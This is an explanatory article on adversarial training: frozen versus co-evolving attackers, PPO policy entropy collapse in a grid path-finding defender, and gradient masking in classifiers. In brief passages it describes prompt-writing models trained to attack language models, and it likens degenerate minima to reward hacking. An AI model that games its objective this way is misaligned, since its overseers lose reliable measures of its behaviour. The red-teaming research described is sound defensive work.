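# Frozen and Co-evolving Attackers in Adversarial Training, and the Collapse of Policy Entropy

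## Attackers, defenders and policy entropy

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning model to respond correctly to inputs that an attacker has altered to make it fail. It was first used on image classifiers, which can give a wrong answer after a change too small for a person to notice. Researchers have since applied it to robots, game-playing agents and language models. Attacks on language models are usually carefully worded prompts. The model being trained is the defender, and whatever produces the attacks is the attacker, even if it is only a calculation.

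In adversarial training, the attacker can be co-evolving or frozen. A co-evolving attacker adapts to each new version of the defender, while a frozen attacker stays as it was at the start. Co-evolution is intuitively appealing because a defender that has met only one fixed opponent may fail against a different one. However, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* that when the attack changed with the defender, the defender's choices lost almost all their randomness within a few iterations, so he froze the source of the attacks. Judging how far this result generalises requires understanding how attacks work, how a policy learns, and what "randomness" measures.

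### Training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as two nested optimisation problems. For a training set of N examples the formula is:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

Here θ stands for the defender's parameters, $x_i$ for the i-th training input, $y_i$ for its correct label, and L for the loss, which grows as the defender's answer gets worse. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the changes $\delta_i$ that the attacker may make. It is usually a box, meaning that no component of the input may move by more than the attack budget ε. The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training.

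Because the maximum is inside the minimum, the attacker must find the worst change to each input for the defender's current parameters. Taken literally, the formula therefore describes a co-evolving attacker. Training against a frozen attacker solves an easier problem, in which the changes come from a source that does not depend on θ. A small value of the min-max objective means that even the worst permitted changes do little harm on average, whereas a small loss against a frozen attacker covers only the changes that attacker makes.

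The same structure applies to agents that act over time. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a survey by Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), replaces loss with reward, so the agent looks for the behaviour that gets the most reward under the most harmful perturbations.

### Gradient attacks and their source network

For a deep network nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly, so attackers approximate it. The cheapest approximation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

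$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which a small change to each input component raises the loss. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every component by the full budget, ε. This crude step can work because the input has many components. If a unit adds up n inputs with weights of average magnitude m, changing each input by ε, with signs chosen to match the weights, shifts the sum by εmn. The shift grows with n, although no single input moves by more than ε. A network that reads four video frames of 84 by 84 pixels has 28,224 inputs, so a budget of 0.001 can shift a sum over all of them by about 28m. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked game-playing networks with this input size, and in many cases a budget of 0.001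 cut the score by half or more.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and looks at the gradient again after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size is α, and the projection Π moves any component outside the permitted box back to its edge. Ahmed, for example, evaluates with ten steps of size 2ε/10 from a random starting point, enough to cross the whole box. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that an attacker using only gradients would rarely do much better.

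Both formulas need a network in which to compute the gradient. That network is the source network, and it need not be the one under attack. Ahmed gives its parameters a letter of their own, φ, to keep them apart from the defender's θ. When the two coincide, the attacker has full access to its target and the attack is a white-box attack. When they differ it is a transfer attack, which relies on the fact that networks trained for the same task tend to share weaknesses. Transfer usually costs strength. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, attacked the image classifier Inception v3 with a one-step method. Computed on Inception v3 itself, the attack produced errors on 69.6% of test images; computed on its relative Inception v4, it produced errors on 43.8%. Huang and colleagues saw the same ordering in games: attacks lost force when they came from a policy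 with a different random initialisation, and lost more when that policy had also learned by a different algorithm, but for most games they still did serious damage. (The ordering can reverse under gradient masking, a state in which a network's gradients no longer reveal its weaknesses.)

A gradient attack has no parameters of its own, so freezing it means fixing φ. The perturbations still vary, because they are recomputed for every input, and a defender that acts in the world will meet new inputs as its behaviour changes. But the attack keeps exploiting the same set of weaknesses. Goodfellow and colleagues used a co-evolving attack in their adversarial training. They kept recomputing the examples against the current model, and its error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Tramèr and colleagues later mixed in attacks from other networks that were already trained and stayed fixed.

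### How a policy learns

In reinforcement learning the defender is a policy, $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, which gives the probability of choosing action a in situation s. The policy acts, collects rewards, and shifts its probabilities toward the actions that led to them. The shift depends on each action's advantage, which *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) defines as $A(a,s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. Q is the expected total reward after taking action a in situation s, and V is the expected total from s when the action is chosen by the policy. A positive advantage means the action is better than the policy's average in that situation. Policy-gradient methods raise the log-probability of each sampled action in proportion to its estimated advantage. Because probabilities add up to one, raising the probability of one action lowers the total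 probability of the others.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that Ahmed's defender uses, restrains these shifts. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to reuse each batch of experience for several rounds of updates without letting the policy run away from the version that had gathered the batch. For the action taken at each step t they track the ratio between its new and its old probability, $r_t(\theta) = p_{\text{new}}/p_{\text{old}}$, and maximise

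$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(r_t(\theta)\hat{A}_t,\; \operatorname{clip}(r_t(\theta),\, 1-\epsilon_c,\, 1+\epsilon_c)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

where $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage. The clip width $\epsilon_c$, commonly 0.2, has nothing to do with the attack budget. Suppose an action had probability 0.30 and turned out well. The objective rewards raising that probability as far as 0.36 and offers nothing for going further. If the action turned out badly, the reward for lowering it ends at 0.24. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no restraint.

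Clipping restrains a PPO policy less than it appears to. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that it limits the incentive to move but does not bound the probability ratio itself. The reference policy also changes at each iteration, because the next batch comes from the updated policy. An action that starts at 20% and gains a fifth of its current probability at every iteration passes 95% at the ninth. The policy can therefore become nearly deterministic in a handful of iterations even if every update stays inside the clip range.

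The second safeguard is the entropy bonus, a term that pays the policy for staying random. The full objective of Schulman and colleagues adds it with a coefficient $c_2$, next to a term that trains the estimate of V:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[L_t^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) - c_1 L_t^{\text{VF}}(\theta) + c_2\, H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

Mnih and colleagues, who credit the idea to Williams and Peng in 1991, found that an entropy bonus improved exploration by keeping policies from settling too early on inferior deterministic behavior. Once a policy stops trying an action, training produces no more evidence about that action, so an early mistake tends to persist. The bonus is optional, and Schulman and colleagues left it out of their comparison on the robot tasks.

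### Entropy in nats

The H in that formula is the entropy of the policy's choice in one situation:

$$H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big) = -\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s)\,\ln \pi(a\mid s)$$

H is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Policy entropy is the average of H over the situations that the policy encounters. In Ahmed's grid world an agent has five actions: wait, up, down, left and right. If all five are equally likely, H is at its maximum, ln 5, or about 1.61 nats. If one action has a probability of 60% and the others 10% each, H is about 1.23 nats. Ahmed's policy fell below 0.2 nats. At 0.2 nats, one action has about 96.5% of the probability if the other four share the rest evenly, or about 95% if only one other action has any probability.

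Those percentages apply to a policy that is equally certain in every situation, but a policy that is completely certain in seven situations out of eight and picks at random in the eighth also averages 0.2 nats. Low entropy is not a fault in itself. An agent one clear step from its goal should take that step every time, and a policy's entropy normally falls as it learns. Entropy collapse means that entropy falls to near zero before the policy has found a good solution, so identifying it requires a measure of success as well as an entropy reading.

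The size of the entropy bonus also matters. With the coefficient of 0.01 that Ahmed uses for adversarial training, a fall in entropy from 1.61 to 0.2 nats lowers the objective by about 0.014. That is small compared with typical advantages, so the bonus only weakly opposes the fall.

Entropy values in nats also aren't comparable across different sets of actions, because the maximum depends on the number of actions. A language model is a policy whose action is the next token, a word or fragment of a word. With 100,000 tokens to choose from, its maximum entropy would be about 11.5 nats.

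### Which side is frozen

Besides gradient attacks, an attacker can be a policy trained by reinforcement learning to make the defender fail. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained such attackers against simulated humanoid robots with fixed weights. Fixing the victim's weights turns the two-player game into an ordinary one-player learning problem, because the victim becomes part of the environment. In one game, the adversary never stood up but still won 86% of episodes, compared with 47% for a normal opponent.

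*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) relies on the same reduction for an adversary that distorts what the defender sees. Freezing this adversary instead of the defender gives the defender a problem of partial observation. It cannot be sure that the situation it sees is the real one, so a memory of past observations can help. When the opponent acts in the shared world, as in the robot games, freezing it leaves the defender with an ordinary learning problem.

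The third kind of attacker is a language model that writes prompts. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) first train the attacker alone against a fixed defender, then alternate between the two, updating one while the other stays fixed. Zhang and colleagues alternate in a similar way. An attacker is frozen only if it stays the same throughout the defender's training, so these attackers, which resume learning at their next turn, are not frozen. *GPT-Red* (2026) and *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) both compare training against a frozen attacker with self-play, in which both sides learn.

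| Kind of attacker | Attacker frozen | Defender frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack (FGSM, PGD) | The source network keeps its weights; the attack still runs afresh on each input | Nothing learns; the attack tests a finished model |
| Trained adversary policy | The adversary keeps its weights while the defender learns to beat it | The defender becomes part of the environment, and the adversary learns to exploit it |
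| Prompt-writing model | The writer keeps its weights but can still sample new prompts | The writer learns to break one unchanging model |

When the defender is frozen, the procedure is only a search for attacks. It is not adversarial training in the sense of the min-max formula, because the outer minimisation is missing.

### Two different collapses

The term "entropy collapse" is applied to both defenders and attackers. In Ahmed's case, the entropy is that of the defender's choice among five moves. Bullwinkel and colleagues use "collapse" to mean that the attacker's prompts become increasingly similar. Two techniques designed to counter entropy collapse did not fix this.

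Attack diversity measures how much an attacker's prompts differ in meaning. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) has the attacker write eight prompts for the same harmful request and converts each into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning. The average distance between the vectors, divided by the same figure for the untrained attacker, gives the share of the original diversity that remains. Attack diversity differs from entropy because an attacker can choose its words quite randomly and still produce eight paraphrases of one trick.

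The two quantities can also respond to different interventions. Ahmed froze the attacker's source to protect the defender's entropy. Tava froze the defender, and the attacker's diversity fell to 0.496 of its starting value after twelve iterations, compared with 0.891 when the defender also trained. Each condition had only one run, so the size of that gap is uncertain. Even if the gap is accurate, it does not contradict Ahmed, because Tava froze a different side and the drop was in a different quantity.

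## A training recipe that freezes the attack source

Ahmed's defender is a single neural network that controls four agents. The agents move on an 8-by-8 grid in which about a tenth of the cells are obstacles, and each agent has its own start and goal. The grids come from *POGEMA* (2024), a software platform that generates path-finding problems for teams of robots and scores the solutions. Each agent sees only a 5-by-5 window around its own cell, encoded as three layers of 0s and 1s, or 75 entries in all. The layers mark the obstacles, the other agents, and one cell that indicates the rough direction of the goal. From these entries, the network chooses one of five moves. Because all four agents use the same network, any weakness in it affects all of them. An agent earns +1 for reaching its goal and receives small penalties for time and collisions. Ahmed measures success as the share of agents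 that reach their goals within 64 steps.

The attacker changes only what the agents see. It may shift every entry of the window by up to a budget ε, but the result must stay between 0 and 1. At a budget of 0.15, a wall's entry can fall from 1 to 0.85 and an empty cell's entry can rise from 0 to 0.15. Rounding each entry to the nearest whole number would undo any attack with a budget below 0.5. Ahmed rules out preprocessing and relies entirely on the training objective for defence, so his results concern what training can achieve against attacks that simple preprocessing would stop.

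### How Adv-PPO trains the defender

Ahmed first trains an ordinary PPO policy, which reaches about 96% success on clean inputs, and freezes a copy as the baseline. The defender starts from this baseline, which is also the source network for the attacks. At the first update, the attacker and the defender have identical weights, so the attack is white-box. It becomes a transfer attack as the defender's weights change.

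Each iteration of Adv-PPO, the simpler of Ahmed's two recipes, starts with the agents acting on clean observations. The trainer then goes through the recorded experience in minibatches and, with a probability of 30%, replaces a recorded observation o with an attacked version õ. It computes the change by FGSM or PGD on the frozen baseline, with a budget of 0.15, and aims to turn the baseline away from the action it prefers on the clean input. Since the agents have already acted by then, the attack never misdirects them during training or reduces the defender's reward. The defender learns to choose the actions that worked on clean observations even when its observations are distorted.

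PPO uses the ratio between the new and old probabilities of each recorded action, and Ahmed computes both at the attacked input. Suppose an agent moved left with a probability of 0.90 on the clean input, and the attack cuts that probability to 0.05. If the ratio divided the new probability at the attacked input by the old one at the clean input, it would start at about 0.06, before any policy update. It starts at 1 when both are computed at the attacked input. This method is approximate because the agent drew its action from the clean probabilities, and the ratio does not correct for that.

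Next comes a penalty on inconsistency. Ahmed takes it from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, which preceded their work on learned adversaries by a year. His version of this state-adversarial regularizer is:

$$R_{\mathrm{SA}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{D}(o,\,\epsilon)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot\mid o)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\theta}(\cdot\mid o+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

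$\mathcal{D}(o,\epsilon)$ is the set of permitted changes to the observation. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal. The parameters $\bar\theta$ have the same values as $\theta$, but no gradient flows through them. Training therefore pulls the policy's output distribution on the attacked input toward its distribution on the clean input, which is held fixed. The trainer searches for the worst $\delta$ with five PGD steps. The search must start from a randomly shifted input because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at the clean input.

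Zhang and colleagues justify the penalty with a theorem that limits how much value a policy can lose to the best possible attacker. The loss is at most a constant times the largest share of probability that a permitted attack can move between actions in any situation. The constant is $2\,[1+\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2]$ times the largest one-step reward, where γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. With Ahmed's γ of 0.95, the constant is 762 times that reward. But the values of two policies can never differ by more than 40 times that reward, so the theorem gives a tighter limit only when no attack moves more than about 5% of the probability in any situation. The theorem supports penalizing these shifts, but it doesn't guarantee that training makes them small enough.

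The weight of the regularizer, κ, stays at zero for the first 5% of training, rises linearly to 0.80 over the next 15%, and then remains there. Ahmed explains the delay by saying that the policy must learn the task before it can afford the constraint, although his defender starts from a baseline that already performs it well. A second penalty, $R_{\mathrm{TR}}$, uses the same divergence but shifts each entry at random by up to 0.08 instead of looking for the worst shift. It involves no attacker, and its weight is 0.80 from the start. The complete loss, which training minimises, is:

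$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PPO}}(\theta;\tilde o)+0.5\,\mathcal{L}_V(\theta;\tilde o)-0.01\,H\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\tilde o)\big]+0.80\,R_{\mathrm{TR}}(\theta)+\kappa(n)\,R_{\mathrm{SA}}(\theta)$$

The entropy bonus is weak against these penalties too. Reducing the random-shift penalty by only 0.018 nats offsets the bonus lost when entropy falls from 1.61 to 0.2 nats.

Every four iterations, Ahmed attacks the current defender with FGSM and PGD at budgets of 0.10 and 0.20, for eight episodes each, and he releases the version with the highest average success under these attacks rather than the last version. When he selected by clean success instead, he typically got an early and somewhat fragile version. Selection under attack matters for the question of entropy because if a policy deteriorates late in training, the released version comes from before the deterioration, and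 the final scores do not show it.

### Where the attacker still moves

Adv-PPO is less frozen than Ahmed's description suggests. The frozen baseline supplies the attacked inputs, but the formula for $R_{\mathrm{SA}}$ defines the worst change as the one that most alters what the current policy, $\pi_\theta$, chooses. Ahmed's training loop, Algorithm 1, refers back to that formula. Unless his code differs, the trainer recomputes the worst change against the defender at every minibatch after the warm-up.

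| Where an attack enters Adv-PPO | Network it is computed on | Attacker | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of the training inputs | PPO baseline | Frozen | The inputs on which PPO raises or lowers action probabilities |
| State-adversarial regularizer | Current defender | Co-evolving | The penalty for inconsistent choices |
| Checkpoint selection | Current defender | Co-evolving | Which version Ahmed releases |

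A recipe that trains successfully thus contains a co-evolving attacker, so co-evolution alone cannot be enough to make entropy collapse. However, the attacks in the regularizer affect the defender differently from those in the training inputs. The regularizer pulls the policy toward the choice it makes on the clean input, whereas the PPO term raises and lowers action probabilities according to noisy estimates of how well each action worked.

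Experiments by Zhang and colleagues on simulated robots show a similar contrast. Ordinary PPO earned a reward of 3,168 on Hopper, a one-legged robot. They then attacked the robot's observations during training, using gradients of the agent's current value estimate. With half the steps under attack, the finished policy earned only 174 even without an attack, and with all steps under attack it earned 6. The regularizer, whose inner attack also followed the policy, produced rewards above 3,500. Under the strongest of five attacks, those policies still earned at least 1,224, compared with 734 for ordinary PPO. Zhang and colleagues reported no entropies and did not try a frozen source, so their failed runs cannot be attributed to the attacker changing during training. The attacks in those runs also disturbed the robot while it was acting, which Ahmed's do not. Still, the results suggest that where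 an attack enters training may matter more than whether it changes during training.

### The certified-radius hinge

The second recipe, Adv-PPO+MACER, continues from the strongest Adv-PPO checkpoint for another 50,000 steps in the environment. It adds a term from MACER, a method that trains classifiers to have a large certified radius. A certified radius comes from randomized smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to an input many times and takes the answer that wins most often. If the top action wins with probability $p_A$ under noise of standard deviation σ, then no change to the input shorter than

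$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can alter the winner. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With Ahmed's σ of 0.10, an action that wins 90% of the time has a certified radius of 0.128, and one that wins 99% of the time has a radius of 0.233.

The hinge penalises a policy whose radius is too small:

$$\mathcal{L}_M=\max\Big(0,\;\gamma_M-\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(\hat p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(\hat p_B)\big)\Big)$$

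Here $\hat p_A$ and $\hat p_B$ are the shares of the top action and the runner-up, estimated from four noisy copies of the observation, and the target $\gamma_M$ is 0.20. The term applies only where the top action under noise matches the policy's choice on the clean input. The noise is random, so the term adds no attacker.

A recipe that draws its training attacks from the frozen baseline can still collapse the defender's policy entropy. Ahmed found that this happened within a few iterations when the hinge weight was 0.30 or more. He explains that the easiest way to satisfy a heavily weighted hinge is to push the probability of the top action to one in every situation.

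The arithmetic supports him. The two $\Phi^{-1}$ values must be 4 apart for the hinge to reach zero. Ahmed defines the shares as counts of winning actions, but counts change in jumps and give no gradient, so a working implementation presumably averages the network's probabilities instead. If the other four actions share the remaining probability evenly, the hinge then reaches zero only when the top action has about 96% of the average probability. If they share it unevenly, the top action needs more. The entropy is then at most 0.24 nats, so a policy that fully satisfied the hinge would be about as certain as the one Ahmed describes as collapsed.

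He therefore keeps its weight at 0.05 and raises the entropy bonus coefficient from 0.01 to 0.05. He also applies the hinge as a separate small step after each ordinary update. The hinge has no equivalent of PPO's clip to limit it, and training became unstable when he added it to the PPO term.

### Results against 21 attacks

Ahmed used 21 attack settings in the final test. Ten are gradient attacks, which he computed on the finished defender itself, and the others imitate faulty sensors with random noise or missing channels.

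| Policy | Clean success | Mean over 21 settings | Worst setting | Mean certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO baseline | 95.8% | 73.3% | 2.5% | 0.088 |
| Adv-PPO | 96.7% | 92.4% | 59.2% | 0.139 |
| Adv-PPO+MACER | 95.0% ± 0.8% | 94.8% ± 0.3% | 77.5% ± 6.0% | 0.141 ± 0.016 |
| Adv-PPO with the hinge applied afterwards | 57.5% | 61.4% | 0.8% | 0.207 |

Each setting consists of 30 episodes with four agents, so one agent more or less changes a score by 0.8 points. The improvement in clean success from 95.8% to 96.7% amounts to a single agent out of 120. In the worst setting, by contrast, 3 agents reached their goals under the baseline and 71 under Adv-PPO, which is far more than luck with the grids could explain. (It was a one-step attack that brought the baseline down to 2.5%; multi-step attacks hurt it much less.)

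Luck with the training run is harder to rule out. The baseline and Adv-PPO come from one run each. The ranges for Adv-PPO+MACER cover three rounds of fine-tuning, all from the same upstream training. In their worst settings, the three rounds scored 72.5%, 75.8% and 84.2%, all above Adv-PPO's 59.2%. Ahmed credits the hinge with the gain, but the fine-tuning also raised the share of attacked inputs from 30% to 40%, multiplied the entropy bonus by five and gave the policy more training. He reports no fine-tuning run without the hinge, so any of these changes may have contributed. Better-preserved entropy could also explain part of the gain, but he doesn't report the entropy of any finished policy.

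The last row of the table describes a separate student network that Ahmed trained with the hinge on trajectories recorded from Adv-PPO. It has the largest certified radius but fails at the task even without an attack. Ahmed attributes the failure to the student's own moves, which take it into situations that the recordings do not cover. The certificate would offer little protection in any case. It holds for the smoothed policy, and smoothing cut clean success to about 65% for every network he tried. The certified radii are also small. A change of 0.15 in all 75 entries has a length of 1.3, more than six times the largest radius in the table.

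Every defender in the table that trained on attacked inputs got them from a frozen source. The scores therefore show that a defender can learn robust behaviour from such a source, but not that it would have failed with one that changed during training.

### The case for freezing the source

That claim rests on a single sentence in Ahmed's description of the method. He writes that policy entropy fell below 0.2 nats within a few iterations in "early experiments" in which the source moved with the defender. He attributes this to the defender continually moving away from an attacker that follows it, and says that "the only stable point is a deterministic policy". He shows no entropy curve and does not report the number of runs or how often he updated the source. The update frequency matters because a source that changes after every minibatch is a very different opponent from one that changes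 every fifty iterations. He also includes no ablation comparing two runs that differ only in whether the source moves.

Ahmed also doesn't report the entropy at the start of the early runs. If they began from the trained baseline, as the final recipe does, their entropy may already have been far below the maximum of 1.61 nats, since a policy with 96% success favors the right move in most situations. A fall from 0.4 to 0.2 nats would mean much less than a fall from 1.5. Ahmed gives no success rate for the collapsed policies either, though his decision to abandon the moving source suggests that the runs went badly.

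Other causes remain possible. Ahmed does not say which penalties were active in the early runs, or at what weights. If he used the same schedule as in the final recipe, the first few iterations may have fallen within the warm-up, when the state-adversarial regularizer had zero weight. Each iteration contains 16 gradient updates, so a few iterations amount to perhaps 50, and he does not report how far the source had moved by then. Entropy can also collapse just as quickly with a frozen source, as it did with the hinge. He responded to that collapse by increasing the entropy bonus, but he does not mention trying this with a moving source.

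His explanation is also too strong as a general rule, because randomness can protect an agent whose observations are unreliable. Zhang and colleagues constructed a counterexample with three situations and two actions, in which the attacker can show the agent any situation in place of the real one. A policy that flips a fair coin has a value of 50 from every starting situation, whatever the attacker does, because the coin flip does not depend on what the agent sees. Of the eight deterministic policies, six earn nothing from any starting situation, and the other two each do worse than the coin from at least one.

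But the same example gives Ahmed some support. One of the eight policies takes the same action everywhere. Its value is 0 from one situation and 100 from the other two, so it averages 67, higher than the coin's 50. A defender that maximises its average reward could end up with this degenerate policy, which no attack on its observations can affect. So a defender could in principle drift toward determinism under a moving attacker, but the attacker's movement alone does not imply that it will.

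*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) uses an adversary that learns alongside the agent, although Ahmed cites it to support the usefulness of a fixed perturbation source. The adversary is a second neural network, and the agent takes a set number of gradient steps before each adversary step. Tessler et al. settled on ten agent steps per adversary step in one variant of the method and one in the other. The adversary does stay fixed during one stage of the algorithm they analysed in theory, in which the agent finds its best response to the current adversary before the adversary changes again.

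Their set-up also differs from Ahmed's. The adversary interferes with the agent's actions but not its observations. In one variant it takes control with a probability of 10%, and in the other it mixes its own action into the agent's with a weight of 10%. Both networks are deterministic policies, so they have no policy entropy to collapse. Tessler and colleagues proved that when the adversary sometimes takes control, some deterministic policy is always optimal, but when it mixes in its own action, the best policy may have to be random. Whether a nearly deterministic defender has failed therefore depends partly on what the attacker is allowed to do.

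Their experiment on speed comes closest to supporting Ahmed. When they reversed the schedule, so that the adversary took more steps than the agent, performance fell. They suggested that either the agent had received fewer updates in the same training time, or the adversary had converged so fast that it drove the agent into a poor solution. The second explanation resembles Ahmed's account of a defender chased into a corner, but the experiment cannot distinguish it from the first. The better-performing schedule also slowed the adversary rather than freezing it.

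## What happens when attacks are computed on the network being trained

Research on image classification gives an older reason for fixing the attack source, with much stronger evidence than Ahmed's single sentence. When a network supplies the gradients for the attacks it trains on, training can lower the loss by making those gradients uninformative, so the network looks robust but isn't. This problem concerns gradients rather than randomness, but if a nearly deterministic policy is another form of the same shortcut, the research on classifiers would explain the collapse that Ahmed reports.

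### Two ways to reach a low loss

The min-max objective calls for the worst permitted change to each input. One-step adversarial training uses the FGSM perturbation instead, so it actually minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(\theta,\; x_i+\delta_i^{\text{FGSM}}(\theta),\; y_i\big)$$

In this loss, the parameters θ determine both the network's answer and, through the gradient, the attack. Tramèr and colleagues argued that a flexible enough network can therefore bring the loss close to zero in two ways. It can become robust, so that no permitted change does much harm, or its loss surface can bend so sharply around each training input that the gradient there no longer points toward the harmful changes. In the second case, FGSM makes perturbations that barely matter, and the loss is low even though other changes of the same size would still fool the network. They call this a degenerate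 minimum and liken it to reward hacking, in which an agent scores well through behaviour its designer never wanted.

Tramèr and colleagues found an example in an Inception v3 classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, had trained this kind of network on one-step attacks computed on the network itself. The one-step attack achieved 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained version. The adversarially trained network's gradients pointed in the wrong direction, though they had not shrunk; their average length was 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the ordinary network. When Tramèr and colleagues spent half the budget on a random step before computing the gradient, the error rate rose from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two gradient steps without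 a random one reached only 58.3%, so close to the original image the gradient was a worse guide than a random direction.

Adversarial training weakened the one-step attacks computed on the network, even when they were used against other networks. An undefended Inception v4 misclassified 31.1% of the images attacked with the adversarially trained network's gradients, compared with 39.2% when the gradients came from an ordinary Inception v3. If the trained network had merely memorised what one-step attacks look like, attacks computed on it should have worked as well on Inception v4 as those computed on the ordinary network.

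Kurakin and colleagues found another shortcut, which they named label leaking. A network trained on FGSM examples classified 76.6% of clean images correctly, but 86% to 89% of attacked ones. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation can reveal the label. A frozen source doesn't rule this out. Ahmed's attack depends on the action the baseline prefers, and its perturbation is plainly visible in the input because clean observations contain only 0s and 1s. A defender could in principle learn to infer the preferred action from the perturbation.

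### What a frozen source leaves exposed

As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of the attacks from other networks that have already finished training. Those attacks do not depend on the defender's parameters, so distorting the defender's loss surface does not weaken them. In every batch, the trainer replaces half the images with attacked versions and picks the source of the attacks at random. The current defender is one of the possible sources, so the method mixes frozen and co-evolving attackers.

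| Attacks used to train Inception v3 | Clean error | White-box one-step error | Worst transfer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Computed on itself | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Itself and two frozen networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Itself and three frozen networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |

The last column gives the highest error among 20 attacks from networks not used in training. For the network trained only on its own attacks, transferred perturbations did more damage than white-box ones, although an attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it. Frozen sources cut the transfer error by about seven points. They also made the gradients more informative, so the one-step attack again achieved 13% or 18% of the iterative attack's loss, depending on the number of sources. Adding a third frozen network barely reduced the transfer error,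 and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that separating the attacks from the defender mattered more than making the attacks diverse.

Training on attacks from the frozen sources did not protect networks against white-box attacks stronger than FGSM. The ensemble-trained networks had error rates similar to those of the network trained on its own attacks, both against iterative attacks and against the attack with a random first step, where the rate was roughly 65%. Mądry and colleagues likewise rejected training on other networks' attacks as a white-box defence, because PGD reliably finds changes that fool the resulting networks. Ensemble training suits a defender whose weights stay secret. In the first round of a 2017 competition, where attackers could not see the weights, one ensemble-trained network classified 95.3% of attacked images correctly.

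Attacks from a frozen source can also become less useful for training as the defender improves. Mądry and colleagues trained a robust classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and it classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. PGD attacks computed on a normally trained copy lowered this only to 86.0%, whereas a 20-step white-box attack lowered it to 45.8%. Ahmed's source is also a normally trained network, so its attacks may have little effect once his defender is robust. Most of the training pressure may then come from the co-evolving attacks in his regularizer.

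### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training can switch suddenly from the robust solution to the degenerate one. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named this switch catastrophic overfitting. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers against attacks that could change each pixel's brightness by up to 8/255 of the full range. Plain FGSM training produced a network that correctly classified 85.2% of clean images and 0.00% of images attacked with 50-step PGD. Starting each training attack from a random point within this limit raised accuracy under attack to 44.0%, but doubling the step size to 16/255 brought it back to 0.00%. Training with seven-step PGD reached 50.7% but took 69 minutes rather than 12, so researchers have kept trying to make one-step training work.

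Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked the switch during training. Around the 23rd pass through the training data, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. They also measured gradient alignment, the cosine between the gradient at an image and at a random point in the box around it. A value of 1 means the loss is linear and FGSM finds the worst change exactly. Alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within one pass.

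Wong and colleagues had suggested that a random start helps because it makes the attacks more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every PGD perturbation in training to a corner of the box, where FGSM perturbations always lie. The networks were just as robust, at 50.6% compared with 50.5%. They argued that a random start helps mainly because it makes the average perturbation shorter, and the linear approximation behind FGSM is more accurate over short distances. FGSM with a shorter step and no randomness reached 45.4%, compared with 45.6% with a random start. At a larger budget of 10/255, accuracy under PGD was again 0% even with a random start.

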